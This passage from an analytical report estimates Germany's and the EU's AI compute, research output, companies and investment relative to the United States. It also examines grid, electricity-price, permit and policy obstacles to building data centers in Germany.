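Such a correction suits the American total better, because the United States dominates the world average. At 20 percent coverage, 1.4 million recorded H100-equivalents would mean a true total of 7 million. Newer data suggest a higher figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of worldwide chip sales, based on financial reports and analysts' figures, that put global capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The United States had about 75 percent of the recorded performance in March 2025. If it has the same share of the 15 million, its total is about 11 million.

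The table shows how the ratio changes if Germany has capacity that the dataset missed.

| Unrecorded capacity in Germany | German total | Ratio to recorded US total (1.4 million) | Ratio if US total is 7 million | Ratio if US total is 11 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26,000 | 54 to 1 | 270 to 1 | 420 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 126,000 | 11 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 87 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 226,000 | 6 to 1 | 31 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
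| 500,000 | 526,000 | 3 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

Counting unrecorded capacity in both countries, including 100,000 H100-equivalents in Germany, puts the ratio of American to German compute between 56 and 87 to 1, which is at or above the original. The ratio seems to fall to 11 to 1 if only the German figure is corrected.

The ratio of 54 to 1 is right only if Germany has between about 100,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents that are not in the data. This is conceivable, since five to nine data centers of the size Telekom has announced, or a larger number of small ones, would be enough. However, EFI says that Germany, unlike the United States, has no very large data centers used exclusively for AI. The ratio therefore more likely understates the American lead than greatly overstates it.

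### Other estimates of German and European compute

Epoch's sales data provide a check on the older dataset's coverage. If the American 1.4 million is still about 75 percent of all recorded capacity, the recorded world total is around 1.9 million, or 12 percent of 15 million. That is within the range Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025. But the sales data don't show in which country buyers installed the chips, so they don't establish how much compute Germany has.

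The European Commission puts the EU's share of world AI compute at under 5 percent. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the EU had about 4.5 percent of the recorded performance in March 2025. The Commission's figure may well come from the same dataset, so the two figures may not independently confirm each other.

The KIRA report puts Germany's share at less than 2 percent. Fox and colleagues took this figure from the data of Pilz and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence either. It is consistent with the commission's figures, which imply about 1.4 percent. By comparison, Germany produces about 4.2 percent of the world's GDP. Fox and colleagues also assume that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so a share below 2 percent would mean fewer than 200,000 in Germany. But this calculation is equivalent to dividing by the coverage rate again, so it has the same weakness.

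The same report also gives a much higher figure, taken from a study by the consulting firm Deloitte. Fox and colleagues cite the study to put Germany's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 1.6 gigawatts of electrical power, their starting point for estimating future demand. Their own formula can be used to convert this into chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and multiplying by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.1 for cooling and other losses gives about 1,560 watts per chip. At that rate, 1.6 gigawatts would supply about one million H100s, nearly 40 times the commission's figure.

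Germany almost certainly doesn't have a million H100-equivalents. That would be 10 percent of the world total that Fox and colleagues assume, and they put the German share at under 2 percent. They also expect Germany to reach at most 225,000 within two to three years if companies and governments complete all known projects. According to EFI, all German data centers and smaller IT installations together used about 20 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 2.3 gigawatts. A million H100-equivalents would account for an implausibly large part of this. The Deloitte figure probably covers a much wider range of equipment than modern AI chips, or describes demand more than installed hardware.

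No one has counted Germany's AI chips. The available estimates of the current stock range from 26,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves out almost all private capacity, to about a million, which conflicts with the other evidence. A figure below 200,000 seems plausible.

A reliable count would need information from the operators. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest clusters and the total extent of their infrastructure. EFI recommends monitoring only data centers built with public money, such as the AI factories and gigafactories, to track how much they are used and for what. This would show how much of JUPITER's time goes to AI, but it would leave out purely private data centers, where most of the unrecorded capacity must be.

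## Where between research and the market does Germany fall behind?

Germany's position relative to the United States worsens at each step from scientific papers to commercial products. Relative to the size of its economy, Germany publishes more AI papers than the United States, but it has just over half as many AI companies and produces less than a quarter as many notable models. The EU shows a similar pattern.

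The table shows the American figure for each indicator divided by the German or European one. A value below 1 means the United States is behind. The adjusted columns account for the size of each economy, using 2023 GDP.

| Indicator | US to Germany | Adjusted for GDP | US to EU | Adjusted for GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Publications on generative AI, 2024 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
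| AI companies, February 2025 | 11 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| AI-related spending, 2023 | 14 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2025 | no figure | no figure | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Notable models, 2023–2025 | 28 | 4.6 | 10 | 7 |

The table omits patents because the commission shows the American total only as a bar in a chart. The rows cover different years and have different weaknesses, so small differences between them mean little.

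### Publications

Germany published 14,415 AI papers in 2024, fewer than China (126,784), the United States (52,821), India (51,593) and the United Kingdom (17,626). Weber and colleagues found the papers by searching Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for keywords from the fields of AI. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews, letters and notes.

They counted each paper in full for every country where an author has an affiliation, so a paper with authors in Munich, Paris and Boston counts once each for Germany, France and the United States. They reason that jointly created knowledge cannot be divided among its authors afterward. The rule favors countries whose researchers often work with partners abroad.

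The count doesn't measure quality, because most of the papers are too recent to judge by their citations, and the complete database that Weber and colleagues would need ends in 2022. Accounting for quality could change the ranking considerably. For example, China publishes the most AI papers overall, but according to the same study, the United States clearly leads in both the number and the relevance of papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. Generative AI made up 16.9 percent of American AI papers in 2024, 13.4 percent of German ones and 8.7 percent of Chinese ones.

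Weber and colleagues point out that Germany's fifth place is also largely due to its size. In 2024, Germany had about 170 AI papers per million inhabitants, slightly more than the United States (about 155) but far fewer than the United Kingdom and Canada (about 250 each). German AI research is therefore solid, but the number of papers does not show that it is outstanding.

### From papers to patents

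Germany had 1,709 transnational AI patent applications from 2020 to 2022, fewer than Japan or South Korea. This count excludes inventions that applicants protect only in their home country, which would inflate the totals of countries with many domestic filings. It slightly favors European applicants, because the European Patent Office is almost a home office for them. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they miss almost all of the generative AI boom.

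Most of the German applications come from large companies such as Siemens, Bosch, Siemens Healthcare, Volkswagen and Bayer. According to EFI, AI accounts for less than 10 percent of transnational patent applications at most of these companies, but 25.7 percent at Siemens Healthcare. The companies presumably patent AI mainly as a component of cars, machines and medical scanners. Such inventions can be very valuable without leading to a model that Epoch AI would list as notable.

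About 90 percent of the patent citations that German AI papers receive come from applicants abroad. The shares for France and the United Kingdom are even higher, so the figure does not show that Germany is unusual in giving its research away.

The figure is based on references to scientific papers in patents. Applicants list the earlier work on which an invention builds, and they have a strong incentive to be thorough because an incomplete list can endanger the patent. According to EFI's endnotes, Häussler and Peter (2026) linked papers to the patents that cite them and checked whether the applicant was based in the same country as the authors' institution.

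Any country with a small share of the world's patents can be expected to have a high foreign share of citations. Suppose that German applicants filed 7 percent of all AI patents and that applicants everywhere cited papers regardless of origin. Applicants abroad would then account for 93 percent of the citations of German papers. France and the United Kingdom file fewer AI patents than Germany, so they have fewer domestic applicants to cite their papers and a higher foreign share. Small patent shares probably explain most of these figures. The 90 percent therefore doesn't show that German companies neglect German research. Testing that would require comparing the domestic share of citations with Germany's share of patents.

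A comparison of papers in the same journal gives better evidence on the use of research, although it covers the natural, life and health sciences as a whole, not just AI. In a study for the commission, Hottenrott and Schaper (2026) counted how often patents cited university papers within two years of publication. EFI reports that, for papers from 2005, they estimated 0.025 fewer patent citations per German paper than per American paper in the same journal. That is a substantial shortfall, since the American average was 0.13. In 2004, German universities did slightly better than universities in leading European research countries such as France, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

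Other scientists, however, cited German papers more often than comparable American ones. Together, these results suggest that inventors use German research less than would be expected from its scientific standing. But EFI cautions that the scientific citations may reflect selection. If German authors find it harder to get into influential American journals, those who succeed may have written unusually good papers. The patent estimates quoted here are also about two decades old. They are consistent with the "European paradox," the old conjecture that Europe excels at science but fails to turn it into prosperity, but they do not prove that it holds for AI.

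### Companies

The counts of 1,980 AI companies in Germany and 21,719 in the United States come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their investors. They include every company that Crunchbase assigns to its "Artificial Intelligence" industry group. Weber and colleagues checked a sample of the company descriptions to see whether the companies work with AI.

The group includes developers of language models, such as France's Mistral, established software companies such as SAP, and start-ups that build a medical chatbot on someone else's model. Each counts as one company, whatever its size. EFI also warns that Crunchbase data are usually biased in favor of the United States.

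Germany has the most AI companies in the EU and the seventh most in the world, but only about 24 per million inhabitants, close to the EU average of 22. The United States has about 64 per million, and the United Kingdom and Canada have nearly as many. A bias toward American companies in the Crunchbase database can't easily explain why Germany is so far behind the United Kingdom, unless Crunchbase also covers other English-speaking countries better than Germany.

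For a second count, Kinne, in *ISTARI Insights Report* (2026), analyzed the websites of about 9 million organizations in China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. He distinguished "AI-native" organizations from those that add AI to an existing business. The United Kingdom and the United States had both high numbers and high shares of AI organizations, while in Germany and France existing companies were more likely to add AI to their business. This supports the ranking from Crunchbase and fits the patent data, in which industrial companies dominate. But organizations write their own websites, and companies have good reason to advertise their use of AI.

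A lack of new companies does not seem to be Germany's main problem. Companies less than five years old make up 31.3 percent of German AI companies, compared with 32.9 percent in the United States and 27.7 percent in the EU. EFI takes this as a sign of lively start-up activity. The share alone is weak evidence, since it also rises when older companies close or move away. Still, it suggests that Germany's disadvantage may lie in what happens to start-ups after they are founded, as well as in how many are founded.

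### Use of AI by firms

The share of German firms that use AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 26.0 percent. Six of the seven EU countries ahead of Germany are Nordic or Benelux countries. Denmark leads with 42.0 percent.

Eurostat's survey covers eight technologies, including text analysis, language or image generation, machine learning and the control of machines that move autonomously. A firm counts as a user if it has at least one of them. A company where one department uses AI to transcribe meetings therefore counts the same as one that has automated its factory.

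Large firms use AI far more often than small ones, but Germany's lead over the EU average is greatest among small and medium-sized firms:

| Employees | Germany, 2025 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| 50 to 249 | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The results of such surveys depend heavily on the question. A survey for the commission's 2024 report found that 10 percent of manufacturers used AI in 2023. A ZEW institute survey cited in the new EFI report puts the share at 28.1 percent for the same year, even though it covers only generative AI, because it counts every firm in which at least some employees use it. By 2025, that share had risen to 55.7 percent among manufacturers and 73.7 percent in the information sector. The ZEW and Eurostat figures show the same direction and speed of change, but different levels of use.

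None of these surveys compares Germany with the United States. They also provide little information about German AI products, because they count a firm that subscribes to an American chatbot as a user. Adoption can therefore rise quickly while German developers fall further behind. But using AI may matter more for productivity than developing it, and Germany is doing reasonably well on adoption by European standards.

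### Spending

Germany lags in AI spending mainly on data and equipment, not on research. EFI's text rounds the OECD's estimate of German AI spending in 2023 to "around 20 billion," but the €22.1 billion in its chart is the better number to cite. It matches the stated 0.53 percent of GDP, whereas €20 billion would be about 0.48 percent.

The estimate covers public and private spending on research and development, data and equipment, so it includes much more than the money investors put into AI companies. The commission notes that precise measurement is difficult and that only these categories can be compared across countries.

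Separating them shows where Germany spends less. The German amounts in the next table and all figures for data and equipment are calculated from the commission's totals and percentages.

| AI-related spending, 2023 | Germany | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | €10.8 billion | €33 billion | €90 billion |
| as a share of GDP | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.35% |
| Data and equipment | €11.3 billion | €97 billion | €220 billion |
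| as a share of GDP | 0.27% | 0.56% | 0.87% |

Relative to GDP, Germany spent more on AI research than the EU average and about three-quarters as much as the United States. Its spending on data and equipment, also relative to GDP, was half the EU average and less than a third of the American rate. So a country can be good at research and still lack what companies need to turn the results into products. However, equipment spending also depends on where operators build data centers, and Germany has disadvantages as a location that are unrelated to its companies' willingness to invest.

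### Venture capital

The widest financial gap is in venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. Investors in the EU put $13.1 billion into AI in 2025, about a ninth of the American total and less than investors in the United Kingdom ($19.4 billion) or China ($16.3 billion).

These figures classify money by where the investor is based. Companies in the EU received $13.8 billion, slightly more than EU investors spent, and companies in the United States received $135.8 billion. The data come from the financial data provider Preqin, as of January 5, 2026. They include only flows among the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, China and Canada, so they omit money from places such as the Gulf states and Japan. There is no separate figure for Germany.

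Adding venture capital to the OECD's spending figures would double-count the money that start-ups get from investors and spend on researchers and equipment.

European investors had less capital than American investors, and they also invested much of it abroad. According to EFI, 53 percent of the venture capital that EU companies received came from within the EU, 31 percent from the United States and 15 percent from the United Kingdom. This means EU investors put about $7.3 billion into EU companies and $5.8 billion, or 44 percent of their total, into companies elsewhere.

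### How well do the commission's explanations fit?

EFI gives three main reasons why European AI start-ups struggle to grow: the fragmented single market, the shortage of venture capital and, in Germany, the taxation of employee shares. It describes how each could hold companies back but does not estimate how much of the gap each causes.

**The single market.** The EU's 27 members have different rules for companies, taxes and employment, so a start-up faces extra costs when it expands to another country. American and Chinese companies can grow in a large home market first. This is a plausible reason why Germany falls behind, but a country can have a lively AI sector without a large, uniform home market. The United Kingdom and Canada have much smaller home markets than the EU, and both have more AI companies than Germany. British companies also attracted $12.1 billion in AI venture capital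 in 2025, almost as much as those in the entire EU. A large, uniform home market may still be necessary for producing a company the size of Google.

The commission's remedy is the 28th regime, a proposed EU-wide legal form. A founder could choose it instead of a national one such as the German GmbH, and keep it when expanding to France or Spain. When the commission reported in February 2026, the regime was still a plan in the EU's strategy for start-ups.

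A 2025 proposal by the law firm Bird & Bird and others shows what the regime might contain. According to EFI, it includes a standard contract for early investments, called EU-FAST and based on American and British models, so that investors wouldn't need to study a different national contract for each deal. It also includes a common employee share plan, called EU-ESOP.

Earlier attempts at European company forms have failed, including one for small and medium-sized companies and one for single-owner companies. This gives supporters of a new form a reason to leave out contentious subjects, but a narrower form would remove fewer obstacles. EFI wants the new form to be as comprehensive as possible. Even a broad company law could only reduce fragmentation, because it would leave languages, customers' habits and most taxes unchanged.

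**Capital.** The shortage of venture capital is the best documented of the three problems, but its causes are less certain. EFI lists four possible causes: fragmented capital markets, strict investment rules for insurers, the way Europeans save, and pensions that rely heavily on current contributions. Because those contributions go straight to current pensioners, they don't build up large pension funds that could invest part of their money in start-ups. EFI hopes the planned Savings and Investments Union, a common European capital market, will help.

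The British figures fit this explanation better than the one about market size. The United Kingdom has large pension funds, and its investors put more into AI than investors in the whole EU do. But London also manages money from abroad, so the British total may be a poor measure of what British savers invest.

It is also unclear how much the lack of capital causes Europe's weakness and how much it results from it. EU investors placed 44 percent of their AI venture capital outside the EU, which suggests that they found too few attractive companies at home, at least at the prices on offer. American investors put about $4.3 billion into EU companies, so promising European start-ups can get money from abroad. More European capital would probably help, but the figures don't show that it would be enough.

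**Employee shares.** Start-ups often can't match the salaries of large companies, so they offer shares instead. In Germany, employees have to pay tax on the value of this benefit when they change employers, or after 15 years at the latest, even if they have not sold the shares. Tax specialists call this "dry income." For example, an engineer who leaves a start-up with shares worth €100,000 would owe €40,000 at a tax rate of 40 percent, but usually can't sell the shares until another company buys the start-up or it goes public. Under EU-ESOP, employees would pay tax only when they receive money, and all gains would count as capital gains.

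The rule makes shares less attractive, and EFI considers a 2023 reform insufficient. But the commission gives no figures on how many specialists turn down jobs because of it. Because the rule applies only in Germany, it also cannot explain why, relative to GDP, the EU as a whole is further behind the United States in notable models than Germany is. It is probably a minor cause, but the German government could remove it without waiting for the rest of the EU.

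**University spin-offs.** Researchers also face obstacles when they try to start a company, according to the commission's chapter on universities. Inventions made at a German university initially belong to the university, so founders have to negotiate for the rights. These negotiations take more than 18 months on average, according to surveys cited by EFI. Some university lawyers fear that generous terms would count as illegal state aid. Professors also need permission to run a company on the side, and most states have no rules for a sabbatical to start one, though Bavaria recently introduced a two-semester leave.

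AI developers release new models every few months, so a start-up could lose its lead during an 18-month delay. However, the surveys cover all fields, and a software company may depend less on patents than one that develops drugs. Several remedies are already being tried. Since 2022, the Technical University of Darmstadt has handed over rights in return for "virtual shares". These give the university part of any later profit but no vote, and require no upfront payment. TU Berlin is leading a test of an arbitration procedure in which each side submits a final offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, which discourages extreme demands.

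## What slows the building of AI data centers in Germany?

The electricity grid is the biggest obstacle. In Europe's most popular data center locations, which include Frankfurt, operators wait an average of seven to ten years for a grid connection. High electricity prices also make German data centers more expensive to run. Complicated permits delay construction, although the commission offers little evidence on how long they take. Spending on German data centers still reached a record €23.5 billion in 2026, according to *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), a press release from the digital industry association Bitkom.

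### Grid connections

A data center needs a grid connection large enough for its peak demand. For a large AI facility, the grid operator may first have to build a substation or reinforce power lines, which can take longer than putting up the building.

EFI writes that a grid connection in Germany takes "on average up to seven years," much longer than in other countries. The phrase mixes an average with a maximum, and seven years is best read as an upper estimate. EFI cites a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and Clean Energy Wire's *Data centres in Germany planning own fossil fuel plants* gives the IEA's estimate as up to seven years. The figure covers only the grid connection, although EFI mentions it in a paragraph about permits.

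Other estimates are higher. RheinEnergie, Cologne's energy supplier, puts the wait in Germany at 10 to 15 years. An IEA commentary gives a range of two to ten years for the EU and a higher average for the five main hubs. Euronews (2026) reports waits of up to 13 years in the most congested markets.

| Area | Wait for a grid connection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | up to 7 years | IEA, as cited by EFI |
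| Germany | 10 to 15 years | RheinEnergie, as cited by Clean Energy Wire |
| EU | 2 to 10 years, depending on the country | IEA |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | 7 to 10 years on average | IEA |
| Most congested main markets | up to 13 years | Euronews |

These figures are hard to reconcile. If seven years were the German maximum, Frankfurt would have to be at or below the bottom of the average range for the five hubs. RheinEnergie's estimate may reflect conditions around Cologne more than in Germany as a whole. The sources may also start counting at different points, such as the first inquiry or the formal application.

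The figures show long waits outside Germany too. Four of the five hubs are in other countries, including France, which EFI praises for its available grid capacity. Much of the problem is that many operators want to build in the same few places. EFI says land and grid capacity are scarcest in the Rhine-Main area around Frankfurt and in Berlin.

AI developers have some freedom to avoid these places, because they can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. A bank, by contrast, may want its servers close to Frankfurt's financial firms and internet connections. Operators seem to be spreading out. Bitkom calls Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, the "shooting star" among German locations, though it still ranks Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, first.

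Operators can also avoid the queue by reusing a building that already has a grid connection. Polarise, a German operator of AI data centers, converted a bank's former data center in Munich in six months, from planning to operation, according to its press release, APA-OTS's *Polarise plant bis Ende 2028 rund 150 Megawatt neue KI-Kapazität in Deutschland* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in promoting this approach, and the supply of old data centers is limited. Still, the example suggests that equipment can be installed quickly once a site has power.

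Some operators plan to generate their own electricity. The American company CyrusOne is building a data center in Frankfurt with the German utility E.ON and wants to add a 61-megawatt gas plant in 2029, according to Modern Power Systems. The plant could later run on fuel containing up to 25 percent hydrogen. Siemens Energy says it is talking to other operators in Germany about similar plants. A gas plant makes an operator less dependent on the grid, but it makes a new data center dependent on fossil fuel for years.

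The queue for grid connections probably overstates real demand. The IEA expects that developers will not complete all their planned data centers, and that finished ones may take several years to fill with servers. If grid operators reserve capacity for projects that nobody builds, other projects wait longer than necessary. Stricter checks on applicants could then shorten some waits without new power lines.

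### Electricity prices

The commission illustrates the effect of electricity prices with a calculation in an endnote. It compares two sites for an AI facility with an average power draw of 100 megawatts, where electricity at one site costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour:

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours per year × €0.10 = €87.6 million per year

EFI rounds this to "just under 88 million euros." The calculation uses industrial electricity prices, but the endnote does not name the countries it compares. Each cent of difference in the electricity price costs about €8.8 million a year.

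The chips cost far more than that. EFI estimates that one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories would require an initial investment of €3 billion to €5 billion, and that GPUs last three to five years, depending on how heavily operators use them. Over four years, the more expensive electricity would add about €350 million, or 7 to 12 percent of that investment.

EFI also says, citing Bitkom, that electricity can make up about half of a data center's operating costs. This is consistent with the calculation if operating costs exclude chip purchases, as they usually do. Once an operator has bought its chips, electricity may be the largest cost it can still influence.

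Electricity prices therefore affect where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. France and the Nordic countries have cheaper and cleaner electricity, according to EFI, and a German company can rent computing capacity there. A data center adds the same amount to the EU's total capacity whether it is in Germany or Sweden. The location matters more to a German government that wants the facilities and the tax revenue at home.

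### Permits

Besides a grid connection, operators in Germany need approvals under building and environmental law. Emergency generators also need approval because of their exhaust. EFI calls the procedures complex and slow, and says that France and Norway handle them faster or coordinate them better.

The evidence for this comparison is thin. For France, EFI cites a fast-track procedure from May 2025 for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. For Norway, it cites a 2021 government brochure in English on how to set up a data center. The brochure may help a foreign investor find the right authority, but it does not show that the authority decides quickly. EFI also notes that a newer Norwegian data center strategy has changed parts of the legal framework.

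The commission does not say how long permits take in Germany, France or Norway, so it is unclear how much time Germany could save by copying the other two. If the grid operator needs seven years to connect a data center, getting the building permit a year earlier may only mean waiting a year longer for electricity. Faster permits would help most for data centers at sites that already have a grid connection, and for the substations and power lines themselves.

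German industry agrees with the commission's diagnosis. Before the government adopted its data center strategy, the industry federation BDI asked for simpler, digital and uniform procedures with reliable deadlines.

### State aid

EU state aid law generally forbids governments to give particular companies an advantage that distorts competition in the single market. Cheap computing time on a public supercomputer can be such an advantage, because competitors have to pay the market price. EFI says that companies may therefore use Germany's public AI compute only for precompetitive work, meaning research that comes before developing a product for sale.

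For example, a start-up could use a public machine to test a new training method with a university, but it would have to rent chips from a commercial provider to run a paid chatbot. This restriction matters more in Germany than in the United States because nearly all of Germany's recorded compute is public, most of it in a single machine, JUPITER.

The rule does not prevent anyone from building a data center, and it may even encourage private construction, since companies can't rely on public machines for their products. But it means that the commission's figure of 26,000 H100-equivalents overstates the recorded domestic capacity that German companies can use commercially.

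EFI wants a rule that lets companies use publicly funded data centers commercially, but does not say how it would work. One option would be to charge companies the market price. This would remove the unfair advantage of subsidized computing, but also the main reason to use a public machine. Companies would also compete with researchers for computing time. The commission also suggests letting companies write off AI chips for tax purposes over a shorter period, in line with the chips' short life.

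### What companies are building

In the fall of 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits each announced a large AI data center, independently of the EU's gigafactory program. Schwarz Digits is the IT company of the retail group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. The table shows these and other private projects as of late 2026.

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | up to 10,000 GPUs, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents | in operation |
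| Schwarz Digits, Lübbenau (Brandenburg) | up to 100,000 GPUs of unknown type | announced in fall 2025 |
| Polarise, sites in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia | about 150 megawatts by the end of 2028 | planned or under construction |
| Large data centers in the Rhineland mining area | no figure | under construction |

The sizes of the first two projects come from EFI. Of the four projects, only Telekom's, in Munich, is in operation. Polarise runs the site and provides the infrastructure for Telekom's cloud. If Telekom has installed all the chips it announced, the site adds about 20,000 H100-equivalents to the 26,000 in EFI's data, an increase of more than three-quarters.

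The site's power supply allows a rough check of Telekom's figure. According to the APA-OTS release, Polarise's planned expansion would have about ten times the capacity of the Munich site, which implies around 15 megawatts in Munich. The formula of Fox and colleagues gives about 1,560 watts for an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment, so 15 megawatts would supply about 9,600 of them. Telekom's figure is therefore plausible, although newer chips draw more power and Polarise also uses part of the site for its own cloud service.

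By the same formula, Polarise's additional 150 megawatts would power about 96,000 H100s. Newer, more efficient chips would provide more computing capacity with the same power. The company expects to deliver the first part in early 2027. Its release does not distinguish sites under construction from planned sites, so it is too early to count all 150 megawatts as upcoming capacity.

The range of possible outcomes is widest for Schwarz Digits, which could install up to 100,000 chips. If each chip were equivalent to one H100, a full build-out would provide 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the recorded German total. If each counted as two H100s, as in EFI's estimate for Telekom, it would provide 200,000. Schwarz Digits may install fewer chips, because an operator can fill a data center in stages and stop if it lacks customers.

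The German government's digital ministry mentioned the projects in the Rhineland in a Bundestag speech without naming the operators. American companies are behind many of the data center projects in Germany, according to Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026).

The only recent figures for the whole industry come from Bitkom, a digital industry association that lobbies for better conditions for data centers. Its figure of €23.5 billion for 2026 is 57 percent higher than the year before, which implies about €15 billion in 2025. These figures cover all data centers, including ones used mainly for storage or ordinary business software, so they do not show how much AI capacity companies are adding.

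Bitkom expects German data centers to use about 23 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from about 20 in 2024. Investment is growing much faster than consumption, which makes sense because companies pay for buildings and chips before the servers run at full load, and AI chips are expensive for the amount of power they use. Consumption may rise steeply in the next few years.

The obstacles have not stopped construction, but they may have kept companies from building more. Bitkom stresses this second point. It says in the headline of its press release that the United States and China are extending their lead, and Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Studie des IT-Branchenverbands* (2026) reports its view that too little computing capacity is being built in Germany. The gap can grow despite record spending in Germany if other countries spend even more.

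### The federal data center strategy

On March 18, 2026, five weeks after the commission delivered its report, the cabinet adopted Germany's first national data center strategy. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger and economics minister Katherina Reiche presented the plan, which is supposed to speed up construction, win public acceptance and make data centers more sustainable, according to heise's *Data centers*.

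The government wants to at least double Germany's total data center capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing, according to the version of the strategy published by the Bundestag. It justifies this partly on national security grounds, saying it wants to prevent hostile actors from using control over networks, computing or financial transactions to put pressure on Germany and Europe.

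Sources give different figures for the target because they measure different things. Metalnomist's *Germany Data Centre Capacity Strategy Targets Major AI and Grid Expansion* (2026) gives a starting point of 2.98 gigawatts, and the digital ministry gives a target of more than six. Burtscher's *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026), a guest article on netzpolitik.org, describes the same target as an increase from about two gigawatts to more than four. Burtscher's figures refer to the power of the IT equipment, while the higher ones probably also include cooling and other systems.

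The AI target is more ambiguous. If "capacity" means computing performance, better chips will provide part of the increase. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so an operator that replaced every H100 with a GB200 would be halfway to quadrupling its capacity without adding a chip. If "capacity" means electrical power, meeting the target would take four times as much power for AI, and the grid would be a much more serious constraint.

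The strategy contains 28 measures on energy, land and permits, and digital sovereignty, which address most of the obstacles the commission describes. According to the consulting firm PwC, the government wants to designate preferred sites for data centers and change permit procedures, including those for emergency power. It also wants grid operators and the industry to agree on common technical requirements for connections, so that data center operators would not have to adapt their designs to each network.

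Bitkom (2026) welcomed the targets on the day of the cabinet decision and called the strategy an important signal, but "no great leap."

By the fall, the government had begun to change the law in two areas:

- **Energy efficiency.** On June 24, the government presented a bill that gives data centers more time to meet efficiency rules and switch to renewable electricity, as Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported. The opposition called it a step backward. In October, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass it the following month.
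- **Trade tax.** The cabinet also approved a reform of the trade tax for data centers, according to Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026). Municipalities receive most of this tax, so the reform is probably meant to make data centers more attractive to the towns that host them.

The efficiency bill lowers costs for operators, and the tax reform may reduce local resistance, but neither adds grid capacity, so an operator in Frankfurt still has to wait for its connection. The strategy is too recent to explain the investment record of 2026, since companies plan projects of this size years in advance.

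### Electricity, water and land

Critics object that the government is encouraging construction while relaxing the rules that limit its environmental harm. Data centers used about 90 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2010, despite large efficiency gains. The Federal Network Agency, whose figures EFI cites, expects them to use 80 to 115 terawatt-hours by 2037, up to 10 percent of German consumption. In a study for the economics ministry, the Borderstep Institute and others expect use to reach about 80 terawatt-hours only in 2045, according to Burtscher.

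The dispute over the Energy Efficiency Act concerns two ratios. The first is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other systems add 20 percent to the IT equipment's energy use. The 2023 version of the act caps PUE at 1.2 for new data centers from July 2026. The second ratio is the share of energy that a data center passes on as usable heat, which has to rise in stages to 20 percent for new facilities by July 2028.

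Relaxing the PUE limit could make the grid problem worse. With a 150-megawatt connection, an operator can run 125 megawatts of IT equipment at a PUE of 1.2, but only 100 megawatts at 1.5. The more efficient data center therefore gets a quarter more computing out of the same scarce connection. This is a good argument for strict limits even for people who mainly want more compute.

A new public register shows that operators can meet such limits, though it covers only part of the industry. Burtscher reports that 319 of an estimated 2,000 data centers published their data under their own names and another 166 reported anonymously. More than a third already meet future PUE requirements, while about a third of those listed individually have a PUE above 1.5. The registered data centers reuse just under 3 percent of their energy as heat. The true averages may be worse, because operators with poor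 results have less reason to publish them.

The industry is asking for practicable requirements and uniform European rules rather than an end to regulation (Bitkom, 2026). The case for practicable requirements is most convincing for waste heat, because a data center can only pass on heat if someone nearby can use it. Polarise plans to heat the neighborhood around its Munich site, but an operator that moves to a rural area for land and grid capacity may find few buildings to heat.

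Bitkom also considers the industry's use of electricity and water "relatively low," according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten. This is fair for electricity at the national level, since the industry's 23 terawatt-hours are less than 5 percent of the roughly 500 that Germany consumes. But a small national share can still overload a single city's network, as the waits in Frankfurt show. The claim about water cannot be confirmed or refuted with the available data because most operators do not publish their consumption. A planned EU label would include water use, but participation would be voluntary.

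Land is a smaller issue nationally, but it is scarce in the Rhine-Main area and Berlin. Reusing industrial sites, as Polarise does, avoids paving over new land. The federal strategy's preferred sites could also steer operators away from crowded areas if the authorities choose places with enough grid capacity.

Public opposition does not seem to be a major obstacle so far. In a Bitkom survey, 66 percent of respondents viewed a new data center in their own town favorably, although 88 percent thought data centers use too much energy. Elektroniknet's *Breite Zustimmung zu Rechenzentrumsausbau* reports that a YouGov poll for another industry alliance also found majority support for expansion, along with concerns about electricity, grids and water. Industry groups commissioned both surveys, and people may answer differently when a company applies to build on a specific site near their homes.

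## Can Europe reach 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute?

The commission wants the EU to provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute within five years, by early 2031, but current plans fall far short of that. The EU's share is just under 5 percent. To double or triple it, the EU's compute would have to grow faster than the world's, which roughly doubles every year. The seven AI gigafactories the EU now wants to support would supply at most about 2 percent of world capacity when they open, if they are built at the minimum size the EU has set. Private companies would have to build nearly all the rest.

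### What the target demands

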